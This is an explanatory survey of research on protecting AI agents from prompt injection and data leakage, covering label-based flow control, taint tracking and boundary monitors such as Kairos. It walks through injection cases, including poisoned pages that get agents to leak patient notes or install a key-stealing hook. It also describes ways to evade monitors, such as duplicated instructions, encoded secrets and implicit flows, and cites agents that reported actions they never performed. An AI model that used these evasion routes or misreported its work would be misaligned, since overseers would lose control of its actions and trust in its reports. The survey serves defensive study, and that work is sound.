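The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Application | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
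|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies. The advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model. Travel was the exception. Many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought no benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

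To measure how much hiding data alone reduces task completion, Costa and colleagues also compared the two agents with policy checks off. FIDES's completion rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic agent's with o1, and 23.7 points lower with GPT-4o. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with an average of about 84% for the unprotected agent.

Many of the failures were intended, because the policies forbid what the tasks require. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In one task that wasn't blocked, the user wanted the password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. The model could see the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but not the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. This broke no policy,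 because labels restrict which data can influence a decision and don't ensure that the decision is good.

### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce *explicit secrecy*, a weaker condition than noninterference. Imagine recording the steps an agent takes and replaying exactly those steps on data that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires every public result to be the same. More precisely, let *g* be the combined effect of the steps on the stored data. For any two starting states *d*₁ and *d*₂,

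if *d*₁ and *d*₂ agree on everything public, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also agree on everything public.

This rules out copying a secret into a public place, which is an *explicit flow*. It doesn't rule out an *implicit flow*, in which the secret determines which steps the agent takes, because the definition holds the steps fixed.

The assistant leaks information in this way when it opens one documentation page if a customer is behind on payments and another if not. If it stored both public addresses in variables before opening the customer's record, the request passes the permitted flow check because the chosen address is public.

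Noninterference would forbid this, but the researchers rejected it as too restrictive. Once an agent had called any tool that may read a secret, it could essentially call no tool that may change something public. Explicit secrecy lets the agent do more. According to Costa and colleagues, tracking labels can enforce explicit secrecy and safety properties, which together are enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Their model also leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

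### The lists that the method needs

In the fourth step of the loop, FIDES labels a tool's results using the set of everything the tool may read and the set of everything it may write. Someone has to supply both sets, since the algorithm does not discover them. Together, they are an inventory of the tool's channels.

Secret data can lose its label without breaking any rule if a tool's declaration leaves out one of the places the tool writes to. Suppose the company declares that its test tool reads the repository and the customer database and writes a test report, but the tool also copies a customer's record into an unlisted debug log.

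1. The assistant runs the tests. FIDES marks the report and the result as secret and hides the result in a variable, so the context stays public.
2. The log keeps its old label, "public", because it isn't in the tool's write set.
3. The assistant reads the log to find out why a test failed. The customer's record enters its context as public data.
4. The assistant emails part of the log to an outside developer and asks for help. The permitted flow check passes.

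The software has enforced every policy correctly, but the record has still left the company. Leaving an item out of a tool's read set causes a similar failure, because the result then gets a label that is too weak.

An overseer can avoid omissions by declaring that a tool may read and write anything, which is nearly true of an unrestricted shell. But if the machine holds one secret file and one downloaded web page, the first command's result and every file on the machine will be labelled (untrusted, secret). The assistant could then neither save its repair under the trusted action policy nor email anyone who lacks permission to read the secret file. A sandbox that limits what the shell can reach would shrink the sets of things it may read and write, making the labels more useful.

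Some effects also fall outside the agent's data store. Costa and colleagues mention that a web search may update a website's visitor statistics. Unless the model of the system includes those statistics, no label can record that the search changed them.

A label can easily be missing, even in Microsoft's own product. The company released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. In the announcement, Microsoft warned that a "tool you forget to label is treated as trusted/public". In its later documentation, the output of an unlabelled tool counts as untrusted by default, which is safer, but the default for confidentiality is still "public". So if an overseer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the policies would limit what text in the salary file can make the agent do, but would not treat the salaries as secret.

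Labelling takes work for each tool. According to Microsoft, connecting a new MCP server to its labelling software requires describing the structure of each tool's output, writing a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and choosing or writing a policy. GitHub has added labels to its own server, which marks files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. The "trusted" label can be wrong if someone has copied outside text into a private repository.

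Microsoft also suggests deriving policies from the hints that MCP servers attach to their tools. For example, a policy could always allow a tool marked as read-only and as having no contact with outside parties. This saves work, but it relies on hints that nobody checks.

Kim and colleagues found no information-flow control in any of the six open-source agents they examined, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked at versions from around the end of 2025, before Microsoft's release.

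### Reducing the number of approvals

When a call fails a policy check, the software can ask a person to approve it instead of blocking it. If these requests are frequent, people may approve them without looking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a system built on top of FIDES and designed to reduce the number of requests.

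PRUDENTIA shows the model which labels its data carry and which policies apply to its tools, so the model can look for a plan that complies. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an untrusted email contains a list of ten jobs, a single endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the user overlooks an injected instruction in that email, the agent may carry it out without asking again.

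On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human input, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential call. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These figures assume that a person would approve every request in a task that ends successfully.

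The researchers also ran 84 attack cases on simulated copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA. It needed no approvals because the user's tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, never required the agent to open a variable. The policies covered clicking and typing but not scrolling, hovering or opening a tab, which the researchers considered inconsequential on these sites. A website can record scrolling and mouse movements, so leaving them out was another decision about which channels to list.

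### Checking a whole plan in advance

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with explicit branches and loops, so a checker can determine which data each action depends on, including data that only determines whether the action happens. SPA therefore covers some implicit flows that explicit secrecy does not. If the plan fails the check, the system stops without letting the model revise it.

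SPA also keeps labels on data between requests. In the paper's example, an agent saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including a bank account number that an attacker supplied. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay that invoice. The model receives only a description of the saved data when it writes its plan. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so the checker can reject a plan that would use it for a payment.

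Attackers succeeded in none of the AgentDojo cases and in 0.2% of the cases in a version with several requests in a row. Turning on the strict checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer one. Most of the loss came from legitimate tasks that had to act on outside data.

### Ways to continue after a block

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an agent can do after the software refuses a call. The system looks for a permitted way forward and may tell the agent to complete a missing step, get approval for that one call, put the data through a registered cleaning tool, or do the risky reading in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy can return values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the system then discards the rest. As with yes-or-no answers, the values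 can still be false.

APPA checks labels before a tool call and again when the result arrives. The first check includes the label of the data the call is expected to read. If it used only the agent's current label, and a tool read a confidential ledger and emailed it in a single operation, APPA would detect the confidential data only after the email had been sent.

Tools without labels get the label "unknown". The agent can work with their output until a sensitive action depends on it. A registered procedure must then determine the label, or the call fails. This is safer than treating unlabelled data as public. It doesn't help when a tool's description is false, and Kravchenko and colleagues assume that the descriptions of labelled tools are accurate.

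No attacks succeeded in 1,320 test runs of APPA, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. On the paper's own set of 20 corporate scenarios, the agent completed 87 to 91% of tasks with APPA. Two configurations of Microsoft's FIDES software completed 36 to 46%, and attacks against them succeeded in 26 to 35% of runs. But the FIDES policies did not include several of the rules that these scenarios test, such as sending something exactly once, so the gap reflects the policies as well as the systems. Removing APPA's suggested ways forward cut one model's completion rate to 35%, still with no successful attacks, which suggests that much of the agent's task completion depends on them.

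Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks without any defence. But *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with two of the same models, the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded in 99.84% of cases against an undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash and in 100% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A model's resistance on this benchmark evidently depends heavily on which attacks the researchers use.

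### Combining labels with a list of permitted effects

PACE makes two checks just before each call. The first uses a graph of where data came from and where it has gone. If a path leads from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, often by blocking the call. The second check expands the call into a list of effects and compares them with the permissions implied by the user's request.

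Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it performed at most three percentage points worse than an undefended agent.

A smaller experiment with one model tested the two checks separately on AgentDojo tasks. Without a defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded. Either check alone reduced this to zero, but the path check, which relies on where data came from, also cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check, which relies on what the user had authorised, cut it to 64.6%.

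Li and colleagues also tested a looser version than the one their proofs cover. It can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the effect check accepts it, so it no longer guarantees that the unsafe path stays cut.

Both checks rely on a *schema*, a written description of each tool's inputs and effects. PACE's basic rule is to refuse a call if the operation or any argument has no schema, so a missing description may prevent the agent from completing a task but doesn't open a channel. An incomplete description is more dangerous. Li and colleagues write that "a path outside the schema cannot enter a certified cut", and their guarantee excludes hidden secondary effects. If the schema for a PDF converter lists only the new file, but the converter also uploads the document, the upload appears neither in the graph nor in the list of effects that PACE compares with the user's request.

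## Tracing influence when no text is copied

FIDES treats everything in an agent's context as an influence on whatever the agent does next. This is safe, but it doesn't show an overseer which web page led to which email. *Taint tracking* is meant to show this by following labels through a computation to find out which sources reached which sinks. It works well on ordinary programs, where a tracker can monitor every instruction that moves data, but a language model has no such instructions to monitor.

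### Following a label through a program

Suppose a phone app reads the user's location, combines it with an account number in a message, and sends the message to a server. A tracker labels the location data "location" and, like FIDES, gives the result of every operation the combined labels of its inputs. The message therefore carries the label "location" when the app sends it, even if the app has converted it into a format nobody would recognise.

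*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) built this kind of tracking into the Android phone system. It labels data at hand-picked sources, including the location service, the camera, the microphone, the address book and the phone's identification numbers, and checks for labels at one sink, the network. The basic rule needed additions to handle cases such as an app that capitalises text by looking up each letter in a table. The "A" in the table isn't private, so TaintDroid also gives the result the label of the letter the app looked up.

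In May 2010, the researchers tried 30 popular apps for just over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 of the apps' 1,130 network connections as carrying private data, and 37 of these were clearly legitimate. The other 68 came from 20 apps, and 15 apps had sent the user's location to advertising servers. Four of them sent it in a binary format, which a search of the traffic for coordinates would have missed. The journal version, *TaintDroid* (2014), reports a similar share of suspicious apps in a second study two years later. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14%.

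Enck and colleagues found no false alarms among the flagged connections, but without the apps' source code they could not tell how many leaks TaintDroid had missed. One known weakness was that TaintDroid doesn't track data inside Android's native functions, which run outside the part of the system it monitors. A general rule covered 913 of 2,844 such functions, and the researchers described the flows through others by hand as needed.

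### Branches that leak

They left out another kind of leak on purpose. Consider a program that takes three steps:

1. Set *y* to 0.
2. If the secret bit is 1, set *y* to 1.
3. Send *y*.

At the end, *y* always equals the secret bit. But the program only assigned constants to *y*, and constants have no labels, so the tracker raises no alarm. By repeating these steps for every bit, a program can leak an entire file without copying any of it. This kind of leak is called an implicit flow. Enck and colleagues excluded implicit flows because tracking them requires analysing the code in advance, slows the phone down and labels too much data. They argued that an app that leaks data this way to avoid detection shows malicious intent, which other tools may be able to detect.

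A partial remedy is to label the program's current position as well as its data. In SPA, the system that checks an agent's whole plan in advance, Girrens and Wang compute the label of each step as

label(step) = label(position) ⊔ labels of the step's inputs,

where the position takes on the label of any condition that led to it. If the secret bit is 1, step 2 now marks *y* as secret. If the bit is 0, the assignment in step 2 never runs, so a tracker that watches only this run leaves *y* unmarked, and the 0 still reveals the bit. SPA can avoid this because its checker reads every branch of the plan, including those that the agent won't take.

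Most agents don't write such a plan, so there are no branches to read. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that protections which ignore control flow are weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Language models fit this description, since a prompt injection is data that the model treats as a command.

### Two simple rules that both fail

Taint tracking requires every transformation to carry a label, and Li and colleagues point out that agents break this requirement by crossing opaque boundaries. The model itself is one such boundary, because nothing records which input words its output came from.

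One simple rule is to give every output the labels of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as the only assumption currently available, because tracking labels through a language model is still an open problem. FIDES uses this rule, which leads to label creep.

The opposite rule labels only visible copies. Suppose the assistant reads that a customer "missed three payments in a row" and tells an outside developer that the client seems short of money. The two texts share no important words, so the label disappears. It also disappears if the assistant writes nothing about the customer but uses the record to decide which page to open.

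*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the first rule is wrong in ordinary software that calls a language model. These programs fill the slots of a prompt template with data, such as a user's question or a retrieved document. In calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12 to 14% of the slots had no effect on the output, according to a panel of three other models. So labelling everything is mostly right for a single short call. But an agent's context also holds the results of many earlier steps, so more of it is likely to be irrelevant to any one action.

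### Keeping only the inputs that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to drop unnecessary labels without having to trust an estimate of influence. Suppose an agent searches for the population of New York City. A trusted page gives 8.4 million, an untrusted page gives about 8 million, and the agent answers 8.4 million. The system then takes three steps:

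1. It removes the untrusted page and calculates how likely the model would now be to give the same answer.
2. If the answer is almost as likely as before, it runs the model again with only the trusted page.
3. It discards the original answer and returns the new one with the label "trusted".

The first step measures *perplexity*, the inverse of the average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to each piece of the answer. A perplexity of 1 means certainty. The system accepts the smaller context if perplexity rises by no more than a set tolerance, which was 0.2 in the agent experiment.

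The third step makes the label reliable. If the system wrongly decides that the untrusted page didn't matter, the new answer may be worse, but the model produced it without reading that page. This holds even if the page contains a prompt injection.

In one test, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets of documents. The method found exactly the right sets for 86% of the 64 questions. It did less well on news articles, where a less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. With the smaller of two Llama 2 models, it found that label for 57% of the 647. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed the label, it dropped an article that the original answer had needed.

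The agent test had only 40 conversations, of which 20 allowed a better label. The method found it in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. The method needs just a few extra model calls if there are two labels, but potentially an exponential number if every document has its own label. An attacker can also add distracting material that stops the system from relaxing the label.

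A small implicit flow remains because the decision to relax the new answer's label depends on the removed documents, even though the answer itself doesn't. If those documents were secret and the assistant can send only public answers, a recipient who gets an answer can infer that the secrets made little difference to it. With two labels, this leaks at most one bit per answer.

### Measuring influence inside the model

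Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to measure influence directly. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much information a passage contributes by making small changes to the model's internal representation of it. If the model's predictions barely change, the passage is contributing little information.

Xu and colleagues proved that this can fail when the model is confident. In their example, a number *u* in the input determines whether the model answers yes, with probability

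*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−20*u*)).

At *u* = 1 the model is almost certain to say yes. The sensitivity of log *p*, where *p* is the probability of yes, to a small change in *u* is 20(1 − *p*), or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so *u* appears to have no influence. But changing *u* to −1 changes the answer to no. It is therefore easy to miss what influences a short, confident decision, such as many of an agent's choices about which tool to call.

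Sightline instead uses *attention*, the weights a model gives each earlier word. The researchers proved that in a standard transformer, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But attention alone doesn't reliably show influence, because a model can attend heavily to text it never uses and barely attend to text that could change its answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real flows.

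With that share set at 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. With the share set at 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels in an agent under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark. All 34 calls that carried out an attack still had a label that would have blocked them.

The miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who writes text to escape notice breaks that assumption. Even without an attacker, tracing with a 1% miss rate would miss dozens of flows for an agent whose work involves thousands.

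### NeuroTaint's three classes of flow

Overseers who use a commercial model can't see its attention weights, but they usually have a log of what the agent did. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which examines such logs after the run. It needs a record of every tool call and result, along with the model's written reasoning. For each sink, it tries to determine which sources influenced the call, and it distinguishes three classes of flow:

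- **Explicit content propagation.** Material from the source appears in the sink, perhaps reworded. In one test, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo but to rewrite it in polished language. The memo then describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment in new words.
- **Implicit control influence.** The source changes whether the agent calls a sink, or which one. A poisoned search result says that the agent must submit all results to an outside address before running any code, and the agent does so.
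- **Asynchronous provenance reuse.** The flow passes through stored memory. An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on one day and puts it in a report several days later.

These classes overlap. Text that returns from memory still has to influence the sink through either its content or the agent's decision. The second example also falls into more than one class, because the agent copies the attacker's web address into the call.

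NeuroTaint builds a *provenance graph* to connect events on different days. Each node is a tool call, with its arguments, labels and session. Each edge shows where a label travelled and NeuroTaint's confidence in that link. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it, and restores them when the agent retrieves it in a later session. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint tests every source that the graph connects to that sink.

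### Four ways to match text

The first tests look for the source's content in the sink's arguments, starting with the cheapest:

| Stage | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token | A unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source's text turns up in the sink | Text that the agent copied without the marker, or sources that NeuroTaint can't mark |
| Shared text | The two texts have enough wording in common | A complete rewrite |
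| Similar meaning | The two texts have similar *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning | One harmful paragraph in a long web page |
| Similar fragment | Any small chunk of the source has a similar meaning to the sink | Content that has faded over several rewrites |

The second stage calculates

overlap = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the shorter text,

and needs a result of at least 0.15. A common subsequence is a series of items that appear in the same order in both texts, possibly with gaps. If the items are words, a 20-word email has to share only three of them with the source. Almost any long web page would pass that test by chance, so an overseer should expect false alarms from this stage unless other settings hold them back.

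### Asking what would have happened otherwise

If all four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for influence on the agent's decision. It replaces one source's result in the log with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

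The formal definition compares two runs of the agent, one with the original source and one with the neutral text. NeuroTaint uses the judging model to predict the outcome instead of carrying out the second run. The model also outputs a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability.

Even a perfect judge would miss some flows. NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so an attacker can evade it by putting the same instruction on two web pages. The agent would still obey the instruction if either page were neutralised, so neither appears to matter. Xu and colleagues proved that removing one copy of duplicated content doesn't change the output if any remaining copy is enough to produce it. They also tested a method that estimates each input's influence by removing it. When they added two more copies of the content, the method's score fell from between 93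 and 97 to between 54 and 69, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

The test's result also depends on the choice of neutral text. The assistant described earlier opens page 3 of the documentation if a customer is behind on payments and page 5 otherwise. If the customer has paid on time, it opens page 5, just as it would if the record were blank. The test finds no influence, yet the site's owner learns that the customer has paid. Noninterference would catch this because it covers every possible record instead of one replacement. The problem also occurs in real prompts. Among 906 input–output pairs where the model was most confident, Xu and colleagues found 84 real flows in which one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it.

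A positive result doesn't prove that anything went wrong. When a user asks the assistant to answer an email, for example, the reply would not exist without that email. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate influence from evidential support, noting that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. NeuroTaint leaves its users to decide whether a flow is harmful.

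### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labels flows from sources to sinks, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a flow. An agent using GPT-4.1 mini ran each scenario five times, and the majority result was the verdict.

NeuroTaint had a *precision* of 0.921, meaning that about 92% of its alarms were correct, and a *recall* of 0.935, meaning that it found about 94% of the flows. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928. The comparison system, a baseline in the style of FIDES, scored 0.522. The numbers of correct verdicts show where each system did well:

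| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text or exact token | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Content scattered in a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Reworded content | 45 | 37 | 34 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow from a supposedly trusted source | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| No flow, ordinary cases | 180 | 179 | 86 |
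| No flow, but source and sink share a topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| No flow, and the model already knew the content | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Rewording caused most of the missed flows, since the signal weakens each time the agent paraphrases.

NeuroTaint's most worrying result is that it raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where the source and sink merely shared a topic. Similarity of meaning can't show whether one text came from the other. A research agent that reads about a subject and then writes about it will constantly produce such cases, but they make up only 3.5% of the benchmark. If these cases had made up half of the 200 scenarios without a flow, and the alarm rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 65%.

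A second model can filter the alarms. Cai and colleagues had several models review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide which actions to block. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real flows. NeuroTaint itself adds about a quarter of a second per run, but it detects a leak only after the record has gone.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The baseline is easy to beat. Half of the scenarios contain a flow, so a program that flagged every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

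The baseline also behaves differently from FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it. In their basic version, any call the agent makes after reading a poisoned search result would count as untrusted, whether or not the agent copied anything. FIDES should therefore catch influence on decisions within a single session, but it would also raise many more false alarms. The baseline's result of 17 out of 40 on these cases is specific to this implementation.

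NeuroTaint and the baseline performed almost equally well on two existing benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. These benchmarks test whether an action was unsafe, so they don't test tracing directly. Still, NeuroTaint's large advantage appears only on a benchmark that its own developers wrote. They had few alternatives, since Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries in this field and found none that covers the complete chain of provenance.

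The labels also describe what each scenario was designed to do, not what happened when it ran. Two of the researchers checked all 400 templates and finalised the labels before comparing the systems, which guards against adjusting them afterwards. But if an agent ignores the planted text, the scenario still counts as containing a flow even though none occurred. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because the agent resisted some attacks before reaching a sink. NeuroTaint correctly reported no flow in those runs, but they were counted as misses.

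Some thresholds vary with the type of scenario. NeuroTaint requires a similarity of 0.60 in ordinary cases but 0.95 under what Cai and colleagues call "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the scenarios designed to contain no flow, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely. An overseer of a real agent couldn't set the threshold that way without already knowing whether there was a flow.

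The study excludes attacks hidden in images and text disguised with lookalike characters. Deliberate encoding would also be difficult to trace. If the assistant combines a card number with a random string, the result shares no words or meaning with the customer's record, so all four matching stages fail. The judging model would then have to detect that a random-looking string depended on the card number.

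### Sources and sinks missing from the lists

NeuroTaint tests only the tools listed in its policy file. The sample policy's sources include web search, reading email and retrieving memories, and its sinks include sending email, running code and posting data to a web address. The default lists cover common high-risk tools, and users can add their own.

The result is like a table with a row for each listed source and a column for each listed sink. Tracing fills in the cells, including some that a search for copied text would leave blank, but it can't add a row or a column. Even the ten flows from supposedly trusted sources added no rows, because NeuroTaint's catalogue already lists searches of internal files and knowledge bases as sources. TaintDroid had the same limit, because it checked only what left through the network.

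The sample policy does not list opening a web page as a sink. NeuroTaint therefore runs none of its tests on the request if the bug-fixing assistant opens a documentation page with ten characters of a customer's record in the address.

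## Recording everything that crosses the machine's boundary

The web request that NeuroTaint ignores still has to leave the assistant's machine over the network. An overseer who records all network traffic will have that request in the log, even if nobody considered opening a page to be a sink.

An overseer can build a machine with very few exits, run the agent inside it, and record everything that passes through each exit, rather than search the agent for channels. Because the overseer built the exits, the list of interfaces is complete, provided that the machine has no other exits.

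### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the main idea a year before Lampson's paper. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that any of them might be malicious and able to run any program. It recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

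- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but suspended this check during most of the operating system's work for the user, so the system did not always invoke the check. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely.

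The panel had little faith in searching for flaws instead. Teams of testers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson pointed out that even if a team had failed to break in, the system's security would still have been unknown.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the general reason three years later in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it means showing that the designer has anticipated every possible threat. They recommended denying access by default and listing what to permit. Their principle of complete mediation, reprinted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, is that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority". Under these two rules, a forgotten entry in the list blocks some legitimate work, which people soon notice, rather than leaving an opening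 they may miss.

### Three channels out of the machine

*Kairos*, published in October 2026, applies this idea to AI agents without modifying them. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, along with its tools and every program it starts. Three channels connect it to the outside:

- The *file* channel leads to the user's working folder.
- The *network* channel sends all traffic through a proxy, a program that decrypts each request so that the monitor can inspect it.
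- The *control* channel carries the user's task in and the agent's reply out.

The monitor records everything that crosses one of these channels as an event with five parts:

event = (channel, direction, operation, object, content).

The invoice assistant could edit a file with an editing tool, a shell command, or a script it had just written. In each case, the monitor records an outgoing write on the file channel, with the file's location and the new text. Unlike Takashita's deny-list, the monitor doesn't depend on the tools' names.

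### Holding an effect until it becomes irreversible

An ordinary monitor has to allow or refuse each action when the agent attempts it. Kairos can also *defer* the decision, which means holding the effect back while the agent continues working. The paper's main example shows why this is useful:

1. Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository. The agent follows a guide written by Eve, an attacker, which tells it to install a pre-commit hook. This is a script that runs automatically whenever somebody saves a change to the project's history.
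2. The agent writes the hook. Many projects use hooks for good reasons, but this one comes from an untrusted page. Kairos puts it in a copy of the folder that only the agent can see.
3. The agent saves a change, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address, and the monitor refuses the request.
4. A separate language model reviews the record of what happened and discards the hook, which never reaches Alice's real folder.

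If the monitor had to decide at step 2, it could refuse the hook and break many legitimate setups, or allow it and leave a malicious script in the repository. Stopping the later request would protect the key that day, but the script would still be there the next time Alice saved a change.

Kairos holds an effect differently depending on where it is going. A file change can go into the temporary copy. A request that only needs confirmation, such as posting a comment, can wait at the boundary while the agent continues with a stand-in answer. But an agent that asks for a web page needs the actual contents, so the monitor must decide whether to allow the request before it is sent.

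After a held effect is refused, the agent's context may still contain a stand-in answer for something that never happened. Kairos cannot edit that context, so it tells the agent which effects it withheld and asks it to continue with the rest of the task.

### How Kairos decides

The monitor first checks each effect against a written policy. It refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else to a judge, who cannot overturn a refusal. In the tests, the judge was a separate language model with no tools, but it could also be a person.

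Kairos cannot follow data through the agent's model, so it compares text at the boundary. If the agent reads a customer number from a source the policy marks as sensitive, and the same number later appears in a web address, the monitor finds a match. If the agent had encoded the number first, the request would still be in the log, but the monitor would not recognise the number. When the developers judge how well the policy works, they therefore assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise data.

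Overseers also cannot use the full log to detect the leak through the choice between pages 3 and 5, because the log contains only the page the assistant opened.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

Kairos gives three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is malicious and whatever the monitor decides:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
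3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

They rest on three assumptions:

1. The monitored channels are the only channels to the outside.
2. The company that provides the model does not work with the attacker. Kairos logs the agent's traffic to this company but always lets it through. An overseer who runs the model inside the virtual machine doesn't need this assumption.
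3. The monitor, the isolation software and the computer they run on work correctly, and no attacker controls them.

The theorems about malicious agents also needed the first assumption. The overseer no longer has to list everything the agent might do, but somebody still has to establish that the virtual machine has only these three exits. That is a much easier problem, because the isolation software stays the same while the agent's behaviour changes with every task, so engineers can study the software once and reuse the result. But the developers of Kairos assume that the isolation works and have not proved it. Anderson's third requirement is also hard to meet, because the trusted part of the system includes a host computer running Linux, which is far larger than GCOS III.

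Some designs cover fewer channels. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a checkpoint for agents' actions with two ways of forcing network traffic through it. Neither covers shared files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine. The paper makes the people who install the system responsible for complete mediation of those channels. All the violations it measured went over the network, so the gap did not affect its results, but an overseer could not treat the interfaces the checkpoint covers as a complete list.

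Kairos also leaves out four kinds of harm: failures of the isolation layer, covert channels, attacks that only stop the agent from working, and harm caused by the reply text alone. If the assistant wrongly tells the user that the invoices are fixed, and the user sends them out, no monitored effect caused the mistake.

The log can still help check some replies. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent's operation can be "claimed but not performed", a state that operating systems never had to handle. If the assistant reports that it emailed a colleague, but no such request crossed the network channel, the overseer can see that the report is false. This works only if the agent cannot write to the log. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three command-line agents and found, among other failures, a resumed session that accepted a forged record and a process that kept running after the agent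 had reported stopping it.

### Test results

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. Each configuration had only one run, so the small increase could be due to chance.

A strict version that refused everything the policy would have deferred had about the same attack success rate but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. So the policy provides most of the security, and deferring to a judge lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks. In ordinary runs, the policy released 83% of effects without consulting the judge, which wrongly refused only one of the effects it received.

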